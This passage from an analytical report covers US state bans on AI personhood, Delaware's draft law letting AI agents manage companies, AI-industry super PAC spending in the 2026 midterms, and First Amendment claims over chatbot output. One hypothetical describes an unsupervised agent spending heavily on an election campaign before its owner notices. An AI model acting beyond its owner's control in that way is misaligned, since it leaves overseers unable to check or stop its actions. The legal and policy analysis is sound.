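Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, makes a related complaint in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. He found that at least nine state legislatures had passed or considered such laws, and that none of the texts required a scientific review, distinguished today's AI systems from future ones, or included a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25–30% for the chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade.

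Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness and that companies should not be able to blame their software for accidents. He suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a major scientific assessment could have triggered a compulsory review. Either version would keep the ban in force for now.

The objection is strongest against Ohio's bill and a similar one in Missouri, which declare AI systems nonsentient, because a legislature can decide who may own property but cannot make a claim about consciousness true by voting for it. It is weaker against North Dakota's definition, which does not address what AI systems can feel. Rost also fears that officials will treat the science as settled, as happened after Congress restricted the use of federal funds for gun-control advocacy in 1996 and research on gun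 violence nearly stopped. The comparison is loose because, as Rost admits, the state laws do not restrict research money.

These laws are ordinary statutes that a later majority can repeal, so Rost goes too far in claiming that they close the question permanently. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged Utah's law partly because it names the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood. The group argued that legislators were trying to "forever bar" their successors from changing course. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing and were asking a court to make policy. A trial judge dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether the law was valid, although Rost's article describes the case as still pending. American legislatures generally cannot bind their successors, so the law's restriction on the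 legislature probably has little effect.

The restriction on courts matters more. Without the statute, a campaigner in Utah could ask judges to extend the common law, as Happy's lawyers did in New York. The campaigner must now seek a repeal, which requires a majority in both chambers and usually the governor's signature, and opponents can block it by controlling just one chamber. A ban of this kind therefore makes political leverage more important. A court could still strike the statute down under the state or federal constitution, but judges have shown no interest in doing so.

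Bans are also limited by state borders. A company from one state can usually do business in others, so a company run by an AI system could have customers in Idaho without being an Idaho company. Jensen warned North Dakota's legislators that an AI system with personhood in South Dakota would have rights in their state too. That is uncertain because states do not have to accept every legal status that another state creates. A new kind of company also might not qualify for Idaho's exemption, which covers entities that its law recognised before July 2022.

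Federal law can override all of these statutes. If Congress gave AI systems the right to own patents, a state could not take it away. Nor could a state deny them the Fourteenth Amendment's protections for persons if the Supreme Court held that the word "person" in the amendment included them. Neither seems likely soon. A more immediate threat to the statutes comes from President Trump, who in a December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that have them.

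An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) found no sign by June that the administration had sued a state or withheld money. The White House has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its policy. Maynard does not think his bill conflicts with the president's order, because the bill does not regulate how businesses use AI. He may bring back a new version. A federal law against state regulation of AI would probably not affect a short definition like Tennessee's. It would be a bigger problem for Ohio's bill, which imposes safety duties and liability on developers.

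## Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI

While other states were passing laws against AI personhood, a Delaware committee was working out how to let AI agents run companies. In June 2026 it proposed a new business form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. An AIC would be a juristic person like any other company. Delaware's choices matter because nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, have their legal home there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

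Nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly, Delaware's legislature, by 19 November 2026. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, the bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber, because it would create a new tax.

The idea came from a legislative resolution that asked the state's AI Commission to design a supervised trial, or "regulatory sandbox", for AI agents in company management. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan worked on the framework while Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez ran a separate group on how to structure the trial. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the principal drafter.

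### What the agent could do

The Delaware General Assembly's draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions in pursuit of "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. Each AIC has one owner, called its member, which designates an agent as manager. The agent runs the business and must keep a signed record of every action it takes. An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, for profit or not, but it must stay within a statement of purpose that the member files with the state.

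No human has to supervise the agent. The draft's general rules allow the member to be an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but the trial rules admit only "entities", which they define to exclude individuals. Every AIC in the trial would therefore belong to another organisation, which must name a human contact and swear that it can shut the agent down. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has to run the business itself and designate a new agent within thirty days.

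Under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, though the proposal's supporters have described the agent's powers more generously. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits. The draft also requires the agent to obey the company's operating agreement, although only the AIC and the member may enforce it.

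| Power | The AIC | Its member | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes, including the whole interest in the AIC | No provision |
| Make contracts | Yes | Yes, for itself | Only on the AIC's behalf |
| Sue to enforce the AIC's rights | In its own name, if the member starts the case | Yes, in the AIC's name | No |
| Enforce the operating agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the agent's training | No provision | Yes | No provision |
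| Choose to dissolve the company | No provision | Yes | No provision |

The draft calls the agent a "person" in one place, its definition of the word, which includes an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager". Other clauses presume that the agent and the AIC know anything the agent can derive from its training, and that the agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. These presumptions would help a victim who had to prove that an AIC knew about a danger, but they give the agent no protection. On the orthodox theory of personhood, duties alone are enough, so the agent might still count as a legal person because the operating agreement binds it. On Kurki's bundle theory it would not, because it has almost none of the incidents of personhood.

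### The supervised trial

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies could take part. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two other members, and the governor would appoint four. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would hold the remaining seats. Four legislators would attend without votes.

Applicants would have to describe the risks of their test and how they would end it. They could also ask for exemptions from Delaware's laws, regulations and licensing rules. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it, and criminal and consumer-protection law would apply throughout. It's unclear which exemptions companies will want. "We'll find out when people apply," Callahan told Spotlight Delaware.

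Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30 months. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve, for example if it broke the law or went beyond its approved activities. The company could appeal to the committee, but the draft rules out the usual judicial review of the committee's decisions.

Before doing business with anyone, an AIC must disclose who owns it, that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where to complain. The draft allows tests only with "counterparties", which it defines as entities. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC in the trial sell to companies and government bodies but not to individual consumers. That would make the trial much safer, but legislators would learn less about how AICs treat ordinary people. The drafters may not have intended the restriction, because Callahan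 has presented the trial as a way to protect "ordinary Delawareans" who deal with AI agents.

The public would learn little while the trial was running. Anyone could look up an AIC's name, owner and stated purpose, because the certificate of formation is a public record. But the draft exempts records that companies submit to the committee, including applications and periodic reports, from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Officials could share these records with other agencies, foreign regulators, auditors and grand juries. An AIC's owner could not publicly disclose complaints or investigation results received from officials unless the law required it.

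This fits badly with what Callahan told the AI Commission when the project began. Government Technology quotes him as promising a trial with "regulators, and the public, involved from the start". Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping security details and trade secrets private, but a narrower exemption could protect those and still let people read accident reports.

The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, while interim reports are optional. The Act expires 36 months after enactment. The draft gives officials up to six months to start the programme. If they took the full six months, the trial and the Act would end together, and the duty to publish might lapse before the report was due.

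### Who would pay for harm

The owners of a limited liability company do not normally owe its debts, and the same would be true of an AIC's member. Victims often try to reach an owner's money by claiming that the company was merely the owner's instrument or agent. The draft also protects the member from such claims, provided the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The protection ends if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

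Much therefore depends on what counts as adequate capital. An AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, which the draft leaves the Secretary of State to set.

The draft also appears to contradict itself. Suppose an AIC holds $10,000 and a court orders it to pay $50,000 in damages. Its liabilities now exceed its assets, so it no longer has adequate capital. One clause requires the member to add money to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and another lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these clauses would make the member cover the damages. But under a third clause, the member does not owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. Zeberkiewicz has said that protection from liability is the main incentive to join the trial, so the drafters probably meant to protect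 the member in this situation. Legislators would need to clarify this before they could judge how generous the proposal is.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks Delaware's draft law is too generous and that its supporters have not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Supporters mainly argue that a legal identity gives victims somebody to sue, but victims can already sue an AI agent's owner. Delaware could register AI agents and make them keep records without limiting anybody's liability.

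Claudio Zucca's economic argument about AI-run companies makes limited liability look riskier. Software is cheap to copy, so an owner can easily split one activity among many companies, each with limited liability. Suppose 100 companies each hold $10,000 and run the same model. If a defect in the model causes $5 million of harm, the companies can pay at most $1 million, and the victims bear the other $4 million.

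Splitting the business can hurt victims even when only one company fails. If one of the hundred causes $200,000 of harm, its victims get at most $10,000, while a single company holding the whole $1 million could have paid them in full. The shared model makes this worse because the companies fail together. An insurance fund might cover two or three failures a year but run out of money if all hundred failed in the same week.

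The owner also has too little reason to prevent the harm. If the chance of the defect is 10%, preventing it saves an expected $500,000. But the owner can lose at most $1 million, so prevention is worth only $100,000 to the owner, who would turn down a $200,000 repair.

During the trial, the committee could probably stop an owner from doing this, because every test needs its own application. But the draft does not limit how many AICs one member may own, and insurance is optional. If the General Assembly later made AICs permanent and dropped the committee, it would need another safeguard, such as setting a minimum capital for all of an owner's AICs together, or requiring insurance, as the European Parliament once suggested for robots.

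### Companies with no members

Shawn Bayern claims that a founder can waive the ninety-day limit on companies without members, and so leave an AI system in control. His claim depends on the model statute's list of rules that a company's operating agreement cannot change, which omits the ninety-day rule. Bayern has also suggested avoiding the limit with two companies that own each other, both controlled by the same software.

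Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of AI, rejects the claim that company law contains such a loophole. Critics have a good argument from the wording, because the model statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and with no members left it's hard to see whose agreement keeps the company going. The ninety-day rule also looks like a grace period for finding a new member, and a judge could refuse to let a founder turn it into permission to have none. Bayern can reply that company law gives founders a lot of freedom and that the drafters could have put the rule on the list. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai and is one of the AIC's main advocates, made a case similar to Bayern's in a 2023 essay in *Science*, arguing that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without humans. Bayern's reading is plausible,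 but a founder who relied on it would be taking a large risk until a court approved it.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's basic argument and found it alarming. LoPucki expected companies controlled by software to do best at crime, partly because nobody can imprison software. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they might not notice when software does. LoPucki also doubted that any one state could stop the practice. States compete for registration fees, and companies can move their legal home quickly, so a state that banned such companies might lose them to another state.

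Delaware's draft would forbid the arrangement Bayern describes, at least for AICs. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change that. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, which prevents two of them from owning each other directly. The draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that is the member of an AIC, though the committee could refuse this during the trial.

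So the tycoon's imaginary company, AI Inc., could not be an AIC. The draft gives AI agents less independence than Bayern thinks they can already get, but it leaves Delaware's existing company law unchanged, so anyone who wanted an ownerless company could still try Bayern's route. The draft also addresses part of LoPucki's worry by requiring AICs to identify themselves and name their owners, which would give people with criminal plans little reason to register one.

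### Whether an AIC could pay for political advertising

The draft does not mention elections or political spending. Since an AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, its member could file a statement of purpose that includes political advertising. An AIC with a different purpose may do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to its business. An AIC that sells software could argue that this covers an advertisement against a tax on software, but it would struggle to justify an advertisement about abortion.

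During the trial, the committee could reject an application that involved political advertising. The Secretary of State could also suspend a test for being "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State". That wording could cover a political advertisement, but an official who used it against a critic would risk a First Amendment lawsuit. The disclosure rules would do little for voters, because an AIC would have to identify itself to the television station that sold it airtime but would not have to tell viewers that an AI agent ran the company. Election law separately requires many political advertisements to identify their sponsors.

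If AICs became permanent, legislators could try to ban them from spending on elections. Since *Citizens United* protects independent political spending by companies, an AIC would have a strong argument that the ban was unconstitutional. The state might answer that an AIC is different because no human chooses what it says. That answer would be weaker if the AIC's owner had approved the spending, because the AIC could then say it was speaking for its owner.

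The draft could also make it harder to keep foreign money out of American elections. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on these elections and from taking part in a company's decisions about such spending. The draft requires an AIC's member to be a Delaware entity, but foreigners can own Delaware entities. If an AI agent alone decided to buy an election advertisement, a foreign owner could claim not to have taken part in the decision. A regulator could reply that choosing the agent's goals and training amounts to taking part, but the existing rule was written for companies in which people make the decisions.

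None of this would give the agent a political right of its own. It might write the advertisement, choose the audience and pay the bill, but the money and any right to speak would belong to the AIC. The agent could not sue a government that blocked the advertisement. Its owner would hold the political leverage, because the owner could retrain or replace the agent, or dissolve the company and take whatever was left after paying the debts.

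An owner with legal control of an agent might still not control it in practice. The draft requires the agent to document what it does, but sets no schedule for anyone to check the records. If the agent worked without routine supervision and its owner checked the accounts once a quarter, it could spend a lot on an election campaign, and the campaign could be mostly over before the owner found out.

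### Why Delaware wants AICs

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and need rules. Callahan points out that the bank Morgan Stanley gives AI agents access to stock-trading platforms, and says nobody is clearly accountable when such agents cause harm. The example is weak because the bank and an agent's owner are both legal persons whom a victim could sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a legal home in the United States, autonomous businesses will move offshore, where American courts cannot reach them. That may be true of some legitimate businesses, but a company that wants to avoid those courts is unlikely to join a trial that requires records and audits.

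The financial reasons are easier to confirm. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. The trial itself would raise little. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000 per company, even 100,000 AICs would bring in $100 million, or about 5% of what Delaware now collects from companies. Delaware is probably more concerned with remaining the favourite legal home for business, a position that Elon Musk and others have attacked. Senator Stephanie Hansen said in Delaware News that the trial would put Delaware "ahead of other states".

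Private business is closely involved too. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out that the official who would run the plan and the founder of the firm building it made the public case for it. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the initiative. The AI Commission was already at work in 2025, so Cuban did not start the initiative. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the law.

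The most visible political pressure has been against the proposal. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the proposal. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. TechSpot describes the main worry as being that owners could escape liability, which also troubled the sponsors of several state bans on AI personhood. Meyer's office said only that it was reviewing the letter.

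Commercial convenience seems to explain most of the proposal. Its supporters do not argue that AI agents have interests the law should protect, and the draft requires every owner to be able to shut its agent down. There is also no sign that voters asked for AICs or that Delaware's politicians would lose votes by refusing them. The draft's safeguards are some evidence that officials also care about protecting the public, although Delaware has a commercial reason to be careful too, since its legal reputation attracts companies.

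This is close to what LoPucki predicted. Companies have leverage over Delaware even without lobbying if officials already fear losing them to another state. The state's dependence on company fees was plain long before anyone drafted the bill, so this leverage could be identified in advance.

The lobbying may come later. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs from the trial into permanent law if the tests go well. The draft lets the General Assembly amend or repeal the rules for existing AICs at any time, a reserved power of the kind Justice Story recommended in *Dartmouth College*. But by the end of the trial, some owners will have built businesses that depend on the liability shield. They will have a strong reason to press for its renewal, and can threaten to move their companies to another state if they don't get it.

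## AI money, an AI-run committee and machine-written speech in the 2026 US midterms

No AICs exist yet, but AI companies and their investors spend heavily on American politics. Before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, two networks of super PACs with ties to rival AI developers campaigned for opposite policies. A much smaller committee in New Hampshire planned to have AI do most of its work, and candidates around the country used AI to make advertisements and text voters.

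### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its mission statement, quoted in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026), opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

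Public First formed a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for the Intercept, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a $1 million donor. Anthropic gave millions to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single quarter. That money may have come from other donors, but a restricted gift can still help a group campaign by freeing up its unrestricted money.

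| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with the closest ties | OpenAI, through its president | Anthropic |
| Policy | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and more room for state laws |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Money spent on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

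The exact amount Leading the Future raised is unclear. In April it claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A mid-2026 count by Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks tech money in politics, found $75.8 million in the group's three super PACs. Some of the difference may be in the group's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

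Sledge traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Such a group builds a very large fund and uses it to punish candidates who oppose the industry and reward friendly ones in both parties. This gives the industry political leverage because a legislator who sees a colleague lose may change their vote even if the industry never contacts them.

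The strategy doesn't require voters to agree with the industry about AI. Wieder reported in the Los Angeles Times that the networks' advertisements were generic and hardly mentioned AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma", and another quoted President Trump's praise of a Utah Republican.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which puts safety duties on AI developers. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district and finished second to Micah Lasher. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. By either count, more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries went to this race.

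Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one that became law, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties, and Leading the Future then supported the final version. Punishing Bores for a proposal that had already failed makes sense mainly as a warning to other legislators.

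The result is poor evidence that the warning worked. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, Lasher was the favourite and was backed by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the winner was hardly a supporter of deregulation. But other legislators may still remember that writing an AI bill brought an $8 million campaign against its author.

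In Utah, hostility to the industry's money seems to have helped one candidate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs during his state senate campaign and won his June contest, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Safe seats and competitive races

The networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge compared their spending with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5% had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

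Its most expensive competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Tech Influence Watch, the tracker that Citation Needed's figures come from, AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Graham's race alone was 6% of that, so the final share for competitive races must be higher than Sledge's figure, which came out five days before the election.

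Molly White, who runs the tracker, reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. About $170 million of the total was crypto money, so the combined result reflects crypto spending more than AI spending.

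White's method is still useful for judging any super PAC's claims of success. Fairshake's spokesman boasted of winning about 92% of its races. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can get a high success rate by giving small amounts to candidates who would win anyway. Legislators who know this will be less afraid of the group, although some may still be grateful for the money.

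Sledge and White therefore measured different things, and their results are consistent. The AI networks mostly avoided the races where money was most likely to matter, and their largest investment in such a race failed. Sledge thinks they avoided these races because the industry realised how unpopular it had become. The networks may also have wanted allies in Congress whichever party won, and backing candidates in safe seats is a reliable way to get them. Both explanations could be true, but the second would apply even if voters liked AI.

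In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First had also already lost its own most expensive campaign. It was therefore too generous to itself when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

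None of these counts can measure how much difference the money made. A losing candidate might have lost by more without it, and a winner in a safe seat would almost certainly have won anyway.

### Whether any of the money concerned AI personhood

There is no sign that any of this money was about AI personhood. Both networks' stated aims concern how strictly governments should regulate AI companies and whether states or Congress should do it. The fight over Bores was about reporting duties and penalties. The advertisements Wieder describes barely mentioned AI, let alone rights for AI systems.

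Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws, which connects it indirectly to the question of AI personhood. Depending on its wording, such a law could displace parts of Ohio's bill, which combines a ban on AI personhood with safety duties and liability for developers. But a developer would want to avoid the duties and liability whether or not it cared about personhood.

The absence of such spending is informative because AI companies were well placed to ask for personhood, with money, access to legislators and a friendly White House. Either they saw little benefit in it or they thought asking would be too unpopular. Without such spending, the midterms also did not test whether money can win legal rights for AI systems.

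### The super PAC that AI was meant to run

Aaron Day, a political activist in New Hampshire, launched a super PAC called StarkFreedom on 22 September 2026. Griffiths (2026) reported in *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* that the PAC would use AI for research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations.

Day chose the goal of costing Republicans control of the Senate. The method was to promote minor-party candidates who would take votes from Republicans, so that Democrats would win close races. Day had some experience of this from 2016, when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire and received nearly 18,000 votes, while the Republican, Kelly Ayotte, lost by 1,017. Nobody knows how many of Day's voters would otherwise have chosen Ayotte or stayed at home.

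Day also had motives of his own. Earlier in 2026 he was running for the Senate, and the Washington Examiner's *Independent gives Trump 10 days to fire Lutnick* describes his ultimatum to the president, which included demands about cryptocurrency, the military draft and the dismissal of the commerce secretary. Day later withdrew from the race and told Semafor that Republicans and the administration had broken commitments made in talks with him. He hoped a divided government would block legislation he disliked, including a bill on crypto markets.

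The committee's plans grew quickly from the four target races Griffiths reported. Ballot Access News' *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC* (2026) listed six candidates, four Libertarians and two from the Constitution Party. By mid-October the list covered eight states, according to Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026). The advertisements were cheap and digital, many were AI-generated, and each state had a different message. The Texas advertisements called the Republican Ken Paxton a "mouthpiece for DC".

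The committee said it would spend up to $2.5 million, though Day said he might spend less. It is unclear how much it spent or who its donors were.

The AI also could not have run the committee alone. Federal law requires every political committee to have a treasurer, who signs its financial reports and is responsible for them. Nobody may spend the committee's money without authorisation from the treasurer or the treasurer's designated agent. A treasurer could let software buy advertisements within a budget, but would still be responsible for the purchases. *Why one spoiler candidate is now trying to replicate his work nationwide* (Everett, 2026) describes Day as using AI to expand his work, which is more accurate than saying that AI was in charge.

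StarkFreedom's first test was New Hampshire, where it supported Edmond Laplante of the Constitution Party. Hubbard (2026), in *Chris Pappas wins New Hampshire 2026 Senate election*, reported that the Democrat, Pappas, beat the Republican, John Sununu. Laplante is very unlikely to have affected the outcome. Pappas won by roughly 87,000 votes, about 356,000 to 268,682, and Laplante received 12,081 (The Green Papers, *New Hampshire 2026 General Election*), so Sununu would have lost even with all of Laplante's votes.

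Laplante's 1.89% was also less than half of the 4% that would have given his party official status in the state. A poll taken two weeks before StarkFreedom launched had him at 2%. Support for minor candidates often fades as an election approaches, so the advertisements may have helped sustain his, but they did not produce the rise that Day wanted.

Republicans also lost in South Carolina and Ohio, two other states on Day's list. Those losses would support his method only if the minor candidate's vote was larger than the winner's margin and came mostly from Republicans. Bigger spenders were also active in both states. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat the Democrat, Sherrod Brown.

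In South Carolina, the AI-assisted committee StarkFreedom attacked Graham, the AI industry's favoured candidate, whom Leading the Future was spending $4.8 million to support. This is consistent with AI being a tool that serves whoever uses it, but it would be hard to explain if AI systems and the companies that make them formed a single political interest.

In Denmark in 2022, an artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party and used an AI model to generate its policies, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). The party was more of an art project than a popular movement, but its goals came from the model. In that respect it went further than StarkFreedom, which had a real budget and real candidates but got its goals from Day.

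### AI-made advertisements and text messages

Ordinary campaigns used AI far more than StarkFreedom did. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified more than 200 AI-generated advertisements by early October. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that the group estimated spending on them at over $100 million. Spending on all campaign advertising had passed $10 billion, so the AI-generated share was about 1%. The true share was probably higher, because researchers can miss a well-made fake or an advertisement scripted by a chatbot.

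One of these advertisements, from Paxton's campaign, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis. It put Talarico's real remarks into an invented scene, and a notice about AI appeared after twenty seconds. No federal law requires such a notice, but Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that some campaigns include one voluntarily.

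Republicans used AI more openly than Democrats. Their Senate campaign committee told Axios that it used AI to make advertisements, analyse data and find small donors (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Republicans said AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make. The lower cost matters most to small groups like StarkFreedom, because a large campaign spends most of its advertising budget on airtime, which costs the same however the advertisement is made.

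Text messages could be a bigger change, because a chatbot can reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that gave AI agents approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. An agent can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and wants to let residents block data centres. He used the agents anyway because he decided they would help his campaign listen to more people.

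Parsi's case shows how competition spreads these tools even to candidates who dislike them. The persuasion is still Parsi's, because the campaign chose the agent's purpose and can stop it at any time. But no human chose the exact words each voter received, and that has become a central issue in court cases about whether the Constitution protects what AI systems write.

### Whose right to speak

AI companies have begun to argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers their systems' output. Such a right has three possible holders, and the difference between them matters for personhood.

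| Holder of the right | Argument | Who has made it | What the AI system would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Building a model is a form of expression, so its output is the company's speech | xAI, in Colorado | No right of its own |
| The listeners | Users have a right to receive the words | Character.AI, in Florida | No right of its own, but the state could less easily ban its messages |
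| The system | The system is a speaker in its own right | Neither company | A right of its own, if a court treated it as a person |

The Florida case began when a mother sued Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. It argued, among other things, that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words and that the chatbot was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. In May 2025 Conway accepted neither argument and allowed the case to continue. Her ruling came before any trial and does not bind other judges, so it did not settle whether chatbot output can ever count as speech.

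The developer xAI argued for its own speech rights in a federal lawsuit in Colorado in the spring of 2026. According to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026), xAI told the court that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, was an expressive act and that Grok's output was protected speech. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because a developer does not know in advance what its model will write.

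The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media. The majority held that a platform's selection of posts is protected when it applies the platform's own editorial standards. It did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to what users seem to like. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a human being with First Amendment rights would have made an expressive choice if a platform's owners left the decisions to an AI tool. Other courts don't have to follow a concurring opinion, but hers gives judges a reason to reject claims like xAI's.

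The listeners' argument avoids Barrett's question because, like Powell's reasoning in *Bellotti*, it does not depend on who is speaking. It has a precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who were to receive the mail and did not need to decide whether foreign governments had a right to send it.

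Suppose a state banned AI agents from texting voters about candidates. A voter who wanted to question a campaign's agent could sue, arguing that the ban blocked information she was entitled to receive. If she won, the agent could keep texting without the court ruling on its legal status. But if the campaign then decided to shut the agent down, the agent could not object, and the voter probably could not either, because a right to receive speech does not normally oblige anyone to keep speaking.

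State bans on AI personhood would not stop courts from protecting an AI system's messages in this way, because the right would belong to humans and come from the federal Constitution.

### Stanger and Schneier's case against protection

The political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier think courts and legislatures should refuse this protection. They first object that developers contradict themselves by calling a chatbot's output speech when a state wants to regulate it, but blaming the user, the software or the machine when the chatbot does harm. When the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI, the company invoked the First Amendment and also argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got around its safeguards.

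Air Canada took the second approach furthest when it argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its customer service chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions, as Stanger and Schneier recount. The tribunal rejected this. Companies rarely argue for something like AI personhood, and Air Canada did so to avoid paying a customer, which is what the sponsors of the state bans fear.

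Stanger and Schneier argue that the First Amendment exists to protect choices made by speakers who can be persuaded, shamed or jailed. Its usual remedy for bad speech is more speech, which works when speaking takes effort and people have attention to spare. A system that can produce millions of personalised political messages an hour undermines both conditions. They would treat words that no person chose as a product and hold the company that built the system responsible for them.

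One proposed law would make companies liable for what their automated systems produce, unless a human adopts the output as their own. A second would treat the ranking of posts to maximise engagement as the platform's own conduct. A third would require disclosure when a machine has generated a political message. The disclosure law has the best chance of surviving a lawsuit, since the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United* even as it struck down limits on spending.

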